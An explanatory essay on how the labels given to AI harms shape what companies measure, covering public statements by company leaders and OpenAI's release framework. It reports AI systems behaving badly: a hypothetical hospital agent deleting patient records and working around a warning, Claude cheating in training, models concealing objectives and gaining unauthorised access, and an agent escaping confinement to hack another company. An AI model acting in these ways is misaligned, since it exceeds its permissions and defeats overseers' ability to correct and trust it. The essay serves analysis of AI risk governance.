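# How the labels AI companies give to catastrophic risk shape what gets measured

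## What do "side effect", "malfunction", "misuse" and "systemic risk" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies, regulators and researchers sort the harms of AI under a few labels. They may call a harm a side effect of a useful product, a malfunction (or "bug"), misuse by a customer, or a systemic risk that nobody in particular caused. These labels cover everything from a chatbot inventing a court case to catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass death or comparable damage.

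People use these terms both to describe problems and to divide up the work of handling them. Engineers handle malfunctions, and whoever polices accounts handles misuse. If the label determines who looks at a problem, it may also affect which tests a company runs before it releases a model, which events are recorded, and whom a court can hold liable. Some critics charge that AI companies treat catastrophe itself as a side effect, a regrettable by-product of something good. Testing that charge requires defining the terms first.

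### Risk, hazard, incident and near miss

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), produced by more than 100 experts with nominees from over 30 countries and organisations, provides the closest thing to a shared vocabulary. It defines a risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm. Its glossary has no entry for "incident" or "near miss", and industries use these terms differently. The most useful distinction is that an incident is an event that did harm, while a near miss is one that could have but did not.

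In a hypothetical case, a hospital asks an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer with little supervision) to free up storage before a software upgrade, and gives it permission to delete files. The agent works out that the quickest way is to delete the largest folder on the server, which holds the patient records.

The permission to delete was a hazard from the moment the hospital granted it. The deletion is a near miss if a technician restores the folder from a backup before anyone needs a file, and an incident if a doctor prescribes penicillin the next morning to a patient whose allergy was recorded in the folder.

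### "Side effect", from medicine to machine learning

The term "side effect" caused trouble in medicine long before AI researchers took it up. Strictly, as François Noël explains in *Adverse effect vs. side effect* (2013), it means any effect of a drug other than the one doctors give it for, so a side effect can be harmless or even welcome.

In 1994, drug regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States endorsed guideline E2A, a common set of rules for reporting harm from medicines. The guideline, which took effect in Europe as the European Medicines Agency's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995), recommends that people stop using the term "side effect" and, above all, that they not treat it as a synonym for "adverse event" or "adverse reaction". A glossary from the Global Health Network (2016) reproduces the passage, which explains that people had used the term "in various ways", usually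 for unfavourable effects but also for favourable ones.

The guideline's drafters objected to "side effect" because it was ambiguous, which is a serious defect in a rule about what a company must report and how fast. They replaced it with defined terms such as "adverse event" and "unexpected adverse drug reaction", and tied these to standards for urgent reports. An adverse event is something bad that happens to a patient on the drug, whether or not the drug caused it, so doctors can record it first and argue about causes later. EUPATI's *Side Effect*, an entry in a glossary for patients, advises against the term and points out that it often implies the drug was the cause. The entry also calls it the layman's word, so the public evidently kept using it after the regulators dropped it. This is a limited precedent for AI. It shows that regulators can take a vague word out of reporting rules,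 but nothing in the guideline's reasoning suggests that the word had been hiding harm.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines "accidents" as cases where a designer had an objective in mind and the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. It sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may give the system the wrong objective, or may know the right one but find it impractical to check often. The system may also have the right objective and still behave badly because of poor training data or too weak a model.

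"Negative side effects" come from a wrong objective. The designer specifies one task and leaves out the rest of the world, unintentionally implying that the rest does not matter. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in its path, and the robot knocks it over because going around would take longer and the reward does not account for vases. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase. But a real room contains many other things the robot could damage, such as electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list them all.

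This definition sets no limit on the size of the damage, so in principle it covers catastrophe, though its best-known example is a broken vase. Amodei and colleagues warn that such a system might cause "major disruptions of the broader environment" for a tiny gain on its task. They also avoided the topic of superintelligent machines because they thought extreme scenarios made the discussion needlessly speculative.

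Four years later, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) made explicit that side effects range from mild ones that users can largely ignore to safety-critical failures, so in this literature the term does not imply that the harm is small. The paper complained that discussion had often focused on catastrophic side effects and overlooked more common ones, particularly those that could be fixed only by withdrawing the product and building a new version. Critics now make the opposite complaint about companies.

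Side effects are harder to measure than to define. A naive penalty on the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the room's present state, *s*ᵢ, and its initial state, *s*₀, would make a robot resist every change, including those that people make. A better penalty compares the room with how it would look if the robot had stood still, but standing still can also cause harm if the robot is holding a heavy box.

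Amodei and colleagues also consider "empowerment", which measures how much information an agent's possible actions carry about the future state of its surroundings. As a proxy measure (a quantity that stands in for the one that matters), empowerment can give a huge harm a tiny score. If an agent can press a button that cuts the electricity to a million homes, that counts as only one bit, because the agent has two options: press it or don't. Empowerment can also be at its maximum when nothing important has happened, if someone in the room writes down everything the agent does.

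*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) pairs three of the 2016 definitions with real cases and examines what they leave out. The 2016 scheme locates errors within the technical design process, so it has no obvious category for a bad decision about where to deploy a system or who should supervise it.

### Misuse, structure and the three groups

Accidents, by definition, exclude intentional harm. Policy analysts paired them with misuse, and the two categories came to look like a complete list. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe objected in 2019. *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a summary of their argument for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes dangers that are neither accidents nor misuse, such as the chance that AI destabilizes nuclear deterrence. That could happen even if every system worked properly and nobody misused one.

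They proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers the often competitive settings where people build and use AI. An analyst taking this perspective would ask whether the technology makes a contest look winner-take-all, or forces a choice between safety and performance. A structural risk arises from incentives rather than from a single error or bad intent. The term "structural" comes from the distinction social scientists draw between structure and agency.

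Bengio and colleagues divide AI risks into three groups. *Malicious use* covers people who deliberately cause harm with AI, through fraud, cyberattacks or weapons. *Malfunctions* occur when a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended. *Systemic risks* come from wide deployment across society, and the 2026 edition discusses two, damage to the labour market and damage to human autonomy. In everyday company language, "misuse" is broader than malicious use because it also includes any use that the maker did not intend or allow. For example, a clinic that uses a chatbot for diagnosis in violation of the chatbot's terms of service is misusing it without malice.

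Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, falls under malfunctions. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), also put it there, alongside reliability problems and bias. The category therefore ranges from fabricated legal citations to loss of control, which some experts think could end in human extinction.

Bengio and colleagues list loss of control under malfunctions, but their discussion of it also touches on malicious use and systemic risks. They allow that somebody could design or instruct a system to undermine human control, which sounds like malicious use. Such a system would be doing what its user intended, so it would not meet their definition of a malfunction. They also describe how competition may push companies to spend less on safeguards, which is a structural cause. They treat "passive" loss of control, where people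 rely on AI for so many decisions that they lose control, partly under systemic risks.

The paper acknowledges this, describing the groups as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Manipulation has the same problem, because it is listed under malicious use although the section also covers emotional dependence that nobody intended to create.

In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues define incident reporting as sharing cases where a system "has failed or been misused" in a potentially harmful way, which includes near misses. They define safety as a low likelihood of harm from misuse or malfunction. Neither definition mentions systemic risks, which make up a third of the classification.

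"Systemic risk" also has a second meaning, as Bengio and colleagues point out. They use the term for harm that comes from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, rather than directly from what a model can do. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses it to mean nearly the opposite: large-scale risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A model that helps a terrorist build a biological weapon poses a malicious-use risk in Bengio and colleagues' terms, but a systemic risk under the Act. Mass unemployment is a systemic risk in their terms, but would count as one under the Act only if someone could trace it to the special capabilities of the most powerful models.

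None of these definitions assigns blame or prescribes a repair, but each leans towards one.

| Label | Where the cause seems to lie | Who tends to get the blame | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect | In what the goal left out | Nobody, if the benefits look large enough | A warning, or a redesign |
| Malfunction | In the system | The developer, or a user who trusted it | A fix and a new test |
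| Misuse | In a person's conduct | The user | A ban, a filter, a prosecution |
| Systemic risk (Bengio and colleagues) | In adoption across society | No single party | Public policy |
| Systemic risk (EU AI Act) | In a powerful model's capabilities | The company that provides the model | Legal duties on that company |
| Structural risk | In incentives and competition | Everyone a little | Rules that change the incentives |

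### Four desks for one deleted folder

In the hospital case, the folder is gone, and someone at the company that sells the agent has to classify the event.

Suppose they call the deletion a bug. An engineer reproduces it, adds a step that requires the agent to ask before removing anything large, checks that the step works and closes the ticket. This improves the product, but the record stays in a bug list that few outsiders will read, and the engineer has no particular reason to wonder whether a smarter agent would find a way around the new step.

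Or suppose the terms of service forbid unattended use on clinical systems, and the hospital's administrator had gone home for the night. The incident would then count as misuse, and the team that polices accounts would suspend the hospital's account. The model would not be changed, so the next hospital would get the same one.

A third employee reads the log and notices that the agent worked around a warning on the folder. This looks like a small early case of a system evading correction. The safety team writes a report, informs a regulator if a rule requires it, and adds a test before the next release. But if the company uses a fixed list of dangers to decide whether a release goes ahead, as OpenAI does with its "Tracked Categories", the event may still fall outside that list.

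A manager may describe the loss as a side effect of letting agents work unsupervised, a known drawback of something customers want, and add a line to the documentation. A policy analyst may call it systemic, because hundreds of hospitals have adopted the same few agents and let go of the staff who used to check such jobs. Both descriptions could be true, but no one is assigned to investigate losses described in either way, so no one opens a file.

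A careful company would send the log to several teams at once, since more than one label can apply to the same incident. An invented case cannot show what real companies do, but it does show how a count could go wrong. Suppose fifty such deletions happen in a year, and staff file thirty as bugs, twelve as misuse and five as side effects, so that only three reach the safety team. Anyone who measures the danger by counting safety reports will count three deletions instead of fifty.

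### Who is to blame for an accident?

Researchers disagree about how much blame these words imply. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, David Krueger (2023) objects to both terms as descriptions of existential risk ("x-risk"), the risk of human extinction or a comparable loss. He argues that "accident" makes a disaster sound unforeseeable, which excuses people who should have known better, and that "misuse" suggests someone intended the harm, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He expects disaster to come instead from somewhat selfish people who accept a bit more risk for everyone in return for a large gain to themselves. He therefore considers most existential risk from AI structural, like climate change, and thinks that sorting it into accident or misuse misdescribes the problem.

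Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that "accident" suggests someone is to blame when the word is applied to products. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, for example, and blame Boeing for them. He said "structural" is the word that sounds as though no person or organisation did wrong. He agreed that "accident" does suggest blamelessness when it isn't applied to products.

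Krueger called this a good point and conceded that there was a rhetorical case against "structural". He still worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, when the incentives push them to be less careful. Steven Byrnes, also in the discussion, pointed out that the presidential commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame.

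Shah and Byrnes have the better examples of how the word "accident" sounds, but Krueger's case doesn't depend on that. He clarified that his main objection is to using "accident" and "misuse" as if they covered everything, and Byrnes came to agree with him on this point. For example, two countries at war could both deploy advanced AI and humanity could die in the crossfire, without either side having misused its system or had an accident with it. Krueger also remarked in the thread that a known side effect is not an accident.

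*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) makes much the same point about malfunctions. Roel Dobbe works in system safety, a field that treats safety as a property of software, people and procedures together. The paper responds to the 2025 edition of the international report. According to that report, malfunctions can cause "unintended harm" even when users mean no harm. Dobbe asks whose intentions count. Lay users can't be expected to spot a flaw inside a model, but once a kind of malfunction is known, developers can foresee it, and they and whoever deploys the system become responsible for preventing the harm. Considering only what users intended risks shifting that responsibility onto users, who are least able to carry it.

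One objection to Dobbe's argument is that developers often cannot anticipate specific failures, as Bengio and colleagues stress, and it seems harsh to blame them for a failure that no test would have revealed. How far this excuses them depends on what they had to foresee. Dobbe's argument requires only that the agent's maker could have known that agents with permission to delete will sometimes delete the wrong thing, even though it could not have known that this agent would delete this folder on this night.

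The agent doesn't have to be unreliable for any of this to happen. Dobbe separates reliability from safety. A face-recognition system can work flawlessly for someone who uses it to persecute a minority, while aviation stays safe despite imperfect weather forecasts because pilots train for surprises. The hospital's agent was told to free up storage, and it did. The failed or missing protections were the permissions, the backups and oversight by the administrator, who was absent.

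The 2026 edition moves partway toward Dobbe's position. Bengio and colleagues now define a malfunction relative to what the developer *or* the user intended, and they list who should be liable for harm by AI agents as a question policymakers have yet to settle.

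## Do AI companies play catastrophic risk down or up?

Some critics say AI companies play down catastrophic risk, treating it as an incidental and fixable drawback of a product that does a great deal of good. Others say the companies play it up, because warnings about the future draw attention away from the harm AI does today and give the companies more influence over the rules. Both groups can quote company leaders in support, sometimes the same leader.

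### What company leaders say in public

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI. IT Brew (2023) reported that Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not sign.

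A company that wanted to hide the danger would probably not have let its chief executive sign that sentence. If companies play down catastrophic risk, they must do so in how they describe the danger after admitting it exists.

*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) comes closest to what these critics have in mind. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, compare AI to electricity reaching a rural American town and, in a footnote, to the car, which they say became broadly beneficial because societies built seatbelts, driving licences and crash tests around it. They mention catastrophic risk once, when they call for an international organisation that could help slow development "when needed". The car comparison makes disaster look like a harm that society learns to manage. But people made cars safer by learning from a long series of crashes, and a catastrophe from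 AI might kill many of the people who would need to learn from it.

In an older statement, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, OpenAI warned that artificial general intelligence could bring "drastic accidents". It argued in the next sentence that the upside was too great for society to stop development forever.

Amodei, who also co-wrote the 2016 paper on accidents, was blunter in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls misalignment, in which an AI system acts on aims its makers did not intend, a real risk that is "not trivial to address". He describes several ways it could end in the extermination of humanity. He also rejects "doomerism" and thinks the odds are good if people act carefully.

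Amodei uses the words "side effect" in his essay when he summarizes the views of pessimists he disagrees with. They expect a powerful AI to seize control of the world's resources in pursuit of its goals, and to destroy humanity as a side effect. The 2016 paper used the term in the same sense in its example of the robot and the vase. The pessimists are not excusing extinction as an acceptable consequence of making a useful product.

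By the summer of 2026 the leaders were openly disagreeing. On 14 July Hassabis proposed a standards body that would test models before release, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He warned that a commercial and geopolitical race was making the risks worse, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Two weeks later more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing development, in case that became necessary. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the signatories. The same day Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that he was surprised the debate was "so filled with doom".

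In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August), Zuckerberg accepts that AI could become powerful enough to endanger humanity. He proposes distributing superintelligence (AI beyond human capacity) so widely that many people's agents keep one another in check. He reasons that people won't adopt agents they can't trust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise them, companies will have solved alignment.

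Amodei had answered much of this seven months earlier. He argued that AI companies train their systems in similar ways, so many systems could fail together, and that a model may behave well in small-scale use but badly elsewhere. A product's popularity would not reveal either problem. Of the leaders quoted here, Zuckerberg plays down the risk the most, by treating wide adoption of the product as evidence that it is safe.

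### What legislators and investors hear

In its policy agenda, OpenAI presents the safety of the most advanced models as a matter of national security and public safety. It names risks related to cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which mostly fall under misuse. It supports state laws in California, New York and Illinois that emphasise transparency and public reporting.

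Amodei also backs the California and New York laws. Although he thinks humanity's survival may be at stake, he argues for limited rules until there is stronger evidence of danger, since badly designed tests could waste time without making anyone safer. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic opposed independent agencies, whistleblower protections and enforcement before harm occurs, while presenting itself as a supporter of strong oversight. Amodei's public position has since hardened. *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026) reports that he called for mandatory safety testing on 27 July 2026.

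On 26 October, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must issue before it first sells shares to the public. In it, the company warned investors that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse the systems, turn them into weapons or allow them to act with a high degree of autonomy (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

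The prospectus also contains details that a company playing down the danger might have left out. Anthropic said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment might decline. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes the company's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports the company's disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests.

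The risk section fills 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus. SpaceX, which owns xAI, used 38 pages out of more than 250. Page counts are a poor measure of candour, though, because many of Anthropic's pages cover matters such as computing costs and dependence on a few customers. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, reached the opposite conclusion from most of the press. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he argues that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as a prosaic problem and downplays the danger "quite a lot".

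The biggest difference between the audiences is in the odds they are given. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan recalled, but the warning that Ortutay quotes from the prospectus gives conditions and no number. Someone who read only that warning would learn that safeguards matter, but not that the chief executive thinks the chance of the worst outcome is at least 10%. The format partly explains the omission, since risk factors tell investors what could hurt their shares, and lawyers are unlikely to want a guess about extinction included.

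Investors do not seem to mind whether AI companies play catastrophic risk down or up. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said he did not care about an AI apocalypse. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the attention was useful before a share sale, because if AI is that dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy more of it to defend themselves. Some investors, however, fear that talk of doom could lead the White House to take a stake in the company. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried more about an ordinary operational failure, like the faulty software update that wiped out much of CrowdStrike's market value.

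### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harm?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, a complaint that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) goes further and accuses AI companies of using such talk as a strategy. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, writes that tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, while AI executives point to a much larger harm in the future. He argues that this makes discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the people who build the systems can control them.

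Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly a sequence of events. In March 2023 Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. Europe was negotiating the AI Act at the time, and the signatories of the May statement then warned about extinction. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated that warning and praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

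This sequence could reflect a strategy, but it could also reflect people saying what worried them. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned it at a secret meeting. The finished Act also imposes duties on the companies behind the most capable models, which is not what a campaign to escape regulation would have sought. People with nothing to sell share the worry too. Fortune (2026) reported that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe.

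Meta fits poorly with the theory that the industry has one strategy. Kayser-Bril notes that experts for Meta and YouTube recently argued in court that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction. This is the tobacco industry's old argument, and Meta is also the company complaining about talk of doom.

He has a stronger case about influence. Hassabis wants a standards body modeled on FINRA, the private, industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street under government oversight, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). AI companies would then pay for their own examiner, which would give them influence even if every warning was sincere.

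In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether frightening stories about AI make people care less about its present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi showed each treatment group five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, a second about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how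 much they would matter.

The existential headlines raised concern about existential risk, increasing ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| What participants rated about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted P |
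|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

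The adjusted P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if this value is below 0.05. Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction from what the distraction theory predicts, though only one of those is significant. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, narrowly missed the threshold and did not recur in the larger third study. Half of the second sample was British and none of the third was, so there could still be an effect confined to Britain.

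The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a reader has a fixed amount of worry. They don't test Kayser-Bril's main claim, which is about politicians, because no participant had to choose which risk to spend limited time on. A legislator with one afternoon for AI may have to choose between a hearing on biased hiring software and one on extinction, even if both seem equally serious.

Talking about extinction also seems a poor way to stir up the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about existential risk have not led to sustained mobilisation, while people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

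### A loud warning about a fixable fault

A company can emphasize a risk and still treat it as an engineering defect, as Amodei's essay does. In one experiment he describes, Anthropic told its model Claude not to cheat in training environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated anyway, apparently concluded that it was a bad person and began to behave destructively in other ways. Anthropic solved the problem, he writes, by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could because this would help researchers understand the environments, which let Claude cheat without seeing itself as bad.

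This is the usual remedy for a malfunction, and Amodei doesn't claim it will always be enough. He expects a vast number of such traps, some of which may become visible only when it is too late, and he admits that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes recognise that it was being tested. But his first two defences are better training and better tools for looking inside models, and he thought Anthropic could feasibly train Claude in 2026 to almost never go against the spirit of its written principles.

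Company leaders also recognise the structural risk that comes from competition, and they mostly look to governments to address it. Altman and Pachocki write that the incentives of commercial and national competition are hard to escape. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, named commercial pressure as one reason companies keep going despite believing that their technology could cause extinction, City AM reported in *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. Companies therefore work on the danger largely as a set of faults to find and fix, and leave the part that comes from racing to an agreement that no single company can make.

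### Telling a sincere warning from a strategy

The timing of a company's statements about AI risk is weak evidence of its motives. Anthropic (2026) submitted a draft of its prospectus on 1 June and three days later called for a global mechanism to slow or pause AI. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Zuckerberg's cheerful article appeared two days before Meta reported a 91% fall in free cash flow. A cynic could see a financial motive in either date, but large companies nearly always have some financial news on the way.

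Costly actions are better evidence. OpenAI stopped training a model after an agent running on it escaped confinement and hacked another AI company, according to Semafor. Anthropic paused some of its own training after similar break-ins (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Pauses are expensive, so a company is unlikely to pause purely for advertising. Still, any company might stop work after its product broke into someone else's computers. A pause before an incident, or one that lasted well beyond the investigation, would be more convincing.

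The rules a company supports are also evidence of whether it plays risk down or up, especially when they would burden it more than its rivals. The California and New York laws exempt smaller companies, so Anthropic was not using them to burden start-ups. But Amodei also wants tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help Chinese developers, which would hurt competitors. Records of what each company's lobbyists asked legislators to add or delete would help to settle the question, as would comparing internal forecasts with public ones. Internal documents eventually provided much of the evidence in the tobacco industry's case.

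Some employees evidently mean what they say about catastrophic risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September that he and his colleagues "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the risk above 10% within a decade, though he considered the risk from current models low. He was supporting Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. But a company may not act on its employees' fears. A harder test is whether a risk the company has warned about will stop it from releasing a finished model that customers want to buy.

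## How do AI companies decide which risks can stop a release?

Several AI companies have published frameworks that list the dangers they test for before releasing a model and set out what they will do if a model proves dangerous. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one of the more detailed, OpenAI puts a risk in a category, chooses tests for it, sets a threshold of dangerous capability, and ties safeguards to that threshold. OpenAI may also study a risk outside the main categories and train its models to avoid it, but the framework sets no threshold for that risk that could hold up a release.

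OpenAI adopted its first framework in December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 on 15 April 2025. It still applied version 2's thresholds when it released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026.

### From a category to a decision

OpenAI calls its three main risk categories Tracked Categories. They cover what a model can do in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research, including research on the model itself. Each category has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. A model reaches Critical if it creates a route to severe harm that has no real precedent, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development as well.

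OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could have done with the tools of 2021. OpenAI can't ask novices to build a weapon, so it relies largely on proxy measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes four. For one, scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used, introduced realistic errors and asked what had gone wrong. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI set the threshold at the score of the 80th-percentile expert.

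| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because a model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions would otherwise score as if it didn't know the answers. Scored this way, Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High to be cautious.

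These scores go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that considers whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and can do so without the group. The board of directors can reverse that decision. The standard for safeguards is also loose. They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, objects that this phrase would fit any level of danger.

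Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical, in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026 the company announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could no longer rule out this level of capability. Version 2 required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it had not specified them in 2025. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules and began monitoring every agent that ran on the model. In one test for the system card, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and combined them into a working attack, while experts supervised without helping. This took 29 hours on a version that lacked some protections, and another 12 on the official release. OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September, with safeguards that its leadership judged sufficient.

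Under a Tracked Category, a company can release a dangerous model only after doing substantial work. The pause and the monitoring were a real burden, but OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough, while it had a product ready to sell.

### How a risk gets into a category

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
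2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: nobody could already cause the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those kinds of people, using the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly undo it.

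OpenAI drew partly on Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, which listed much the same criteria but did not require a risk to be measurable.

If a capability fails one of the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, OpenAI can make it a Research Category. OpenAI then promises to work on tests and threat models (descriptions of how the harm would happen), but doesn't promise to run those tests at every release. The five Research Categories in Version 2 are long-range autonomy (carrying out a long plan without human direction), sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

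OpenAI tracked nuclear weapons in 2023 and moved them to this list in 2025, though not because the danger is small. It cited physical obstacles, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, and the need for classified information to study the subject fully. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about nuclear weapons and checks that they do.

A good argument for the measurability rule is that a test that can't tell dangerous models from safe ones would stop releases at random, or never, and people inside the company would soon learn to ignore it. But a company can respond to uncertainty in more than one way. OpenAI could not tell whether Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, so it took precautions as though it had. It also could not measure nuclear capability properly, but in that case it removed the category from the list of things it must test at each release.

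### Persuasion against the five criteria

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion as a risk and scored it, like the other tracked risks, before and after safeguards. Version 2 dropped persuasion and did not make it a Research Category. The day after Version 2's release, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

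OpenAI gave two reasons for excluding persuasion. It believes many of the challenges of AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and it found that persuasion did not fit its criteria. It did not say which criterion persuasion failed, so a reader has to check persuasion against each one.

| Criterion | Case for tracking persuasion | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Governments already run influence campaigns, and a better persuader could run bigger ones | The path from a changed opinion to thousands of deaths is long |
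| Measurable | Researchers can test whether a model changes people's minds | A changed answer in a survey says little about an election or a riot |
| Severe | A campaign could incite mass violence or wreck a public health programme | A stolen election need not kill anyone or have a price |
| Net new | AI makes personal persuasion of millions of people cheap | Propaganda and targeted advertising existed before 2021 |
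| Instantaneous or irremediable | Nobody can rerun history after a fraudulent vote | Opinions usually shift slowly, and people can answer false claims |

The case for letting persuasion risks stop a release is weakest on severity, mainly because OpenAI measures severity in deaths, grave injuries and dollars. Damage to a democracy, however bad, can't reach the threshold unless it leads to violence or economic collapse. Another company could reasonably define severity differently.

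OpenAI had been measuring persuasion for more than a year before it dropped the category, so measuring it was probably not the deciding problem. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o's persuasive ability "medium". It compared later models' arguments with those of people on a Reddit forum where users ask others to change their minds, and tested whether one model could persuade another to give it money. These tests were crude proxies, as are many of the tests in the categories it kept.

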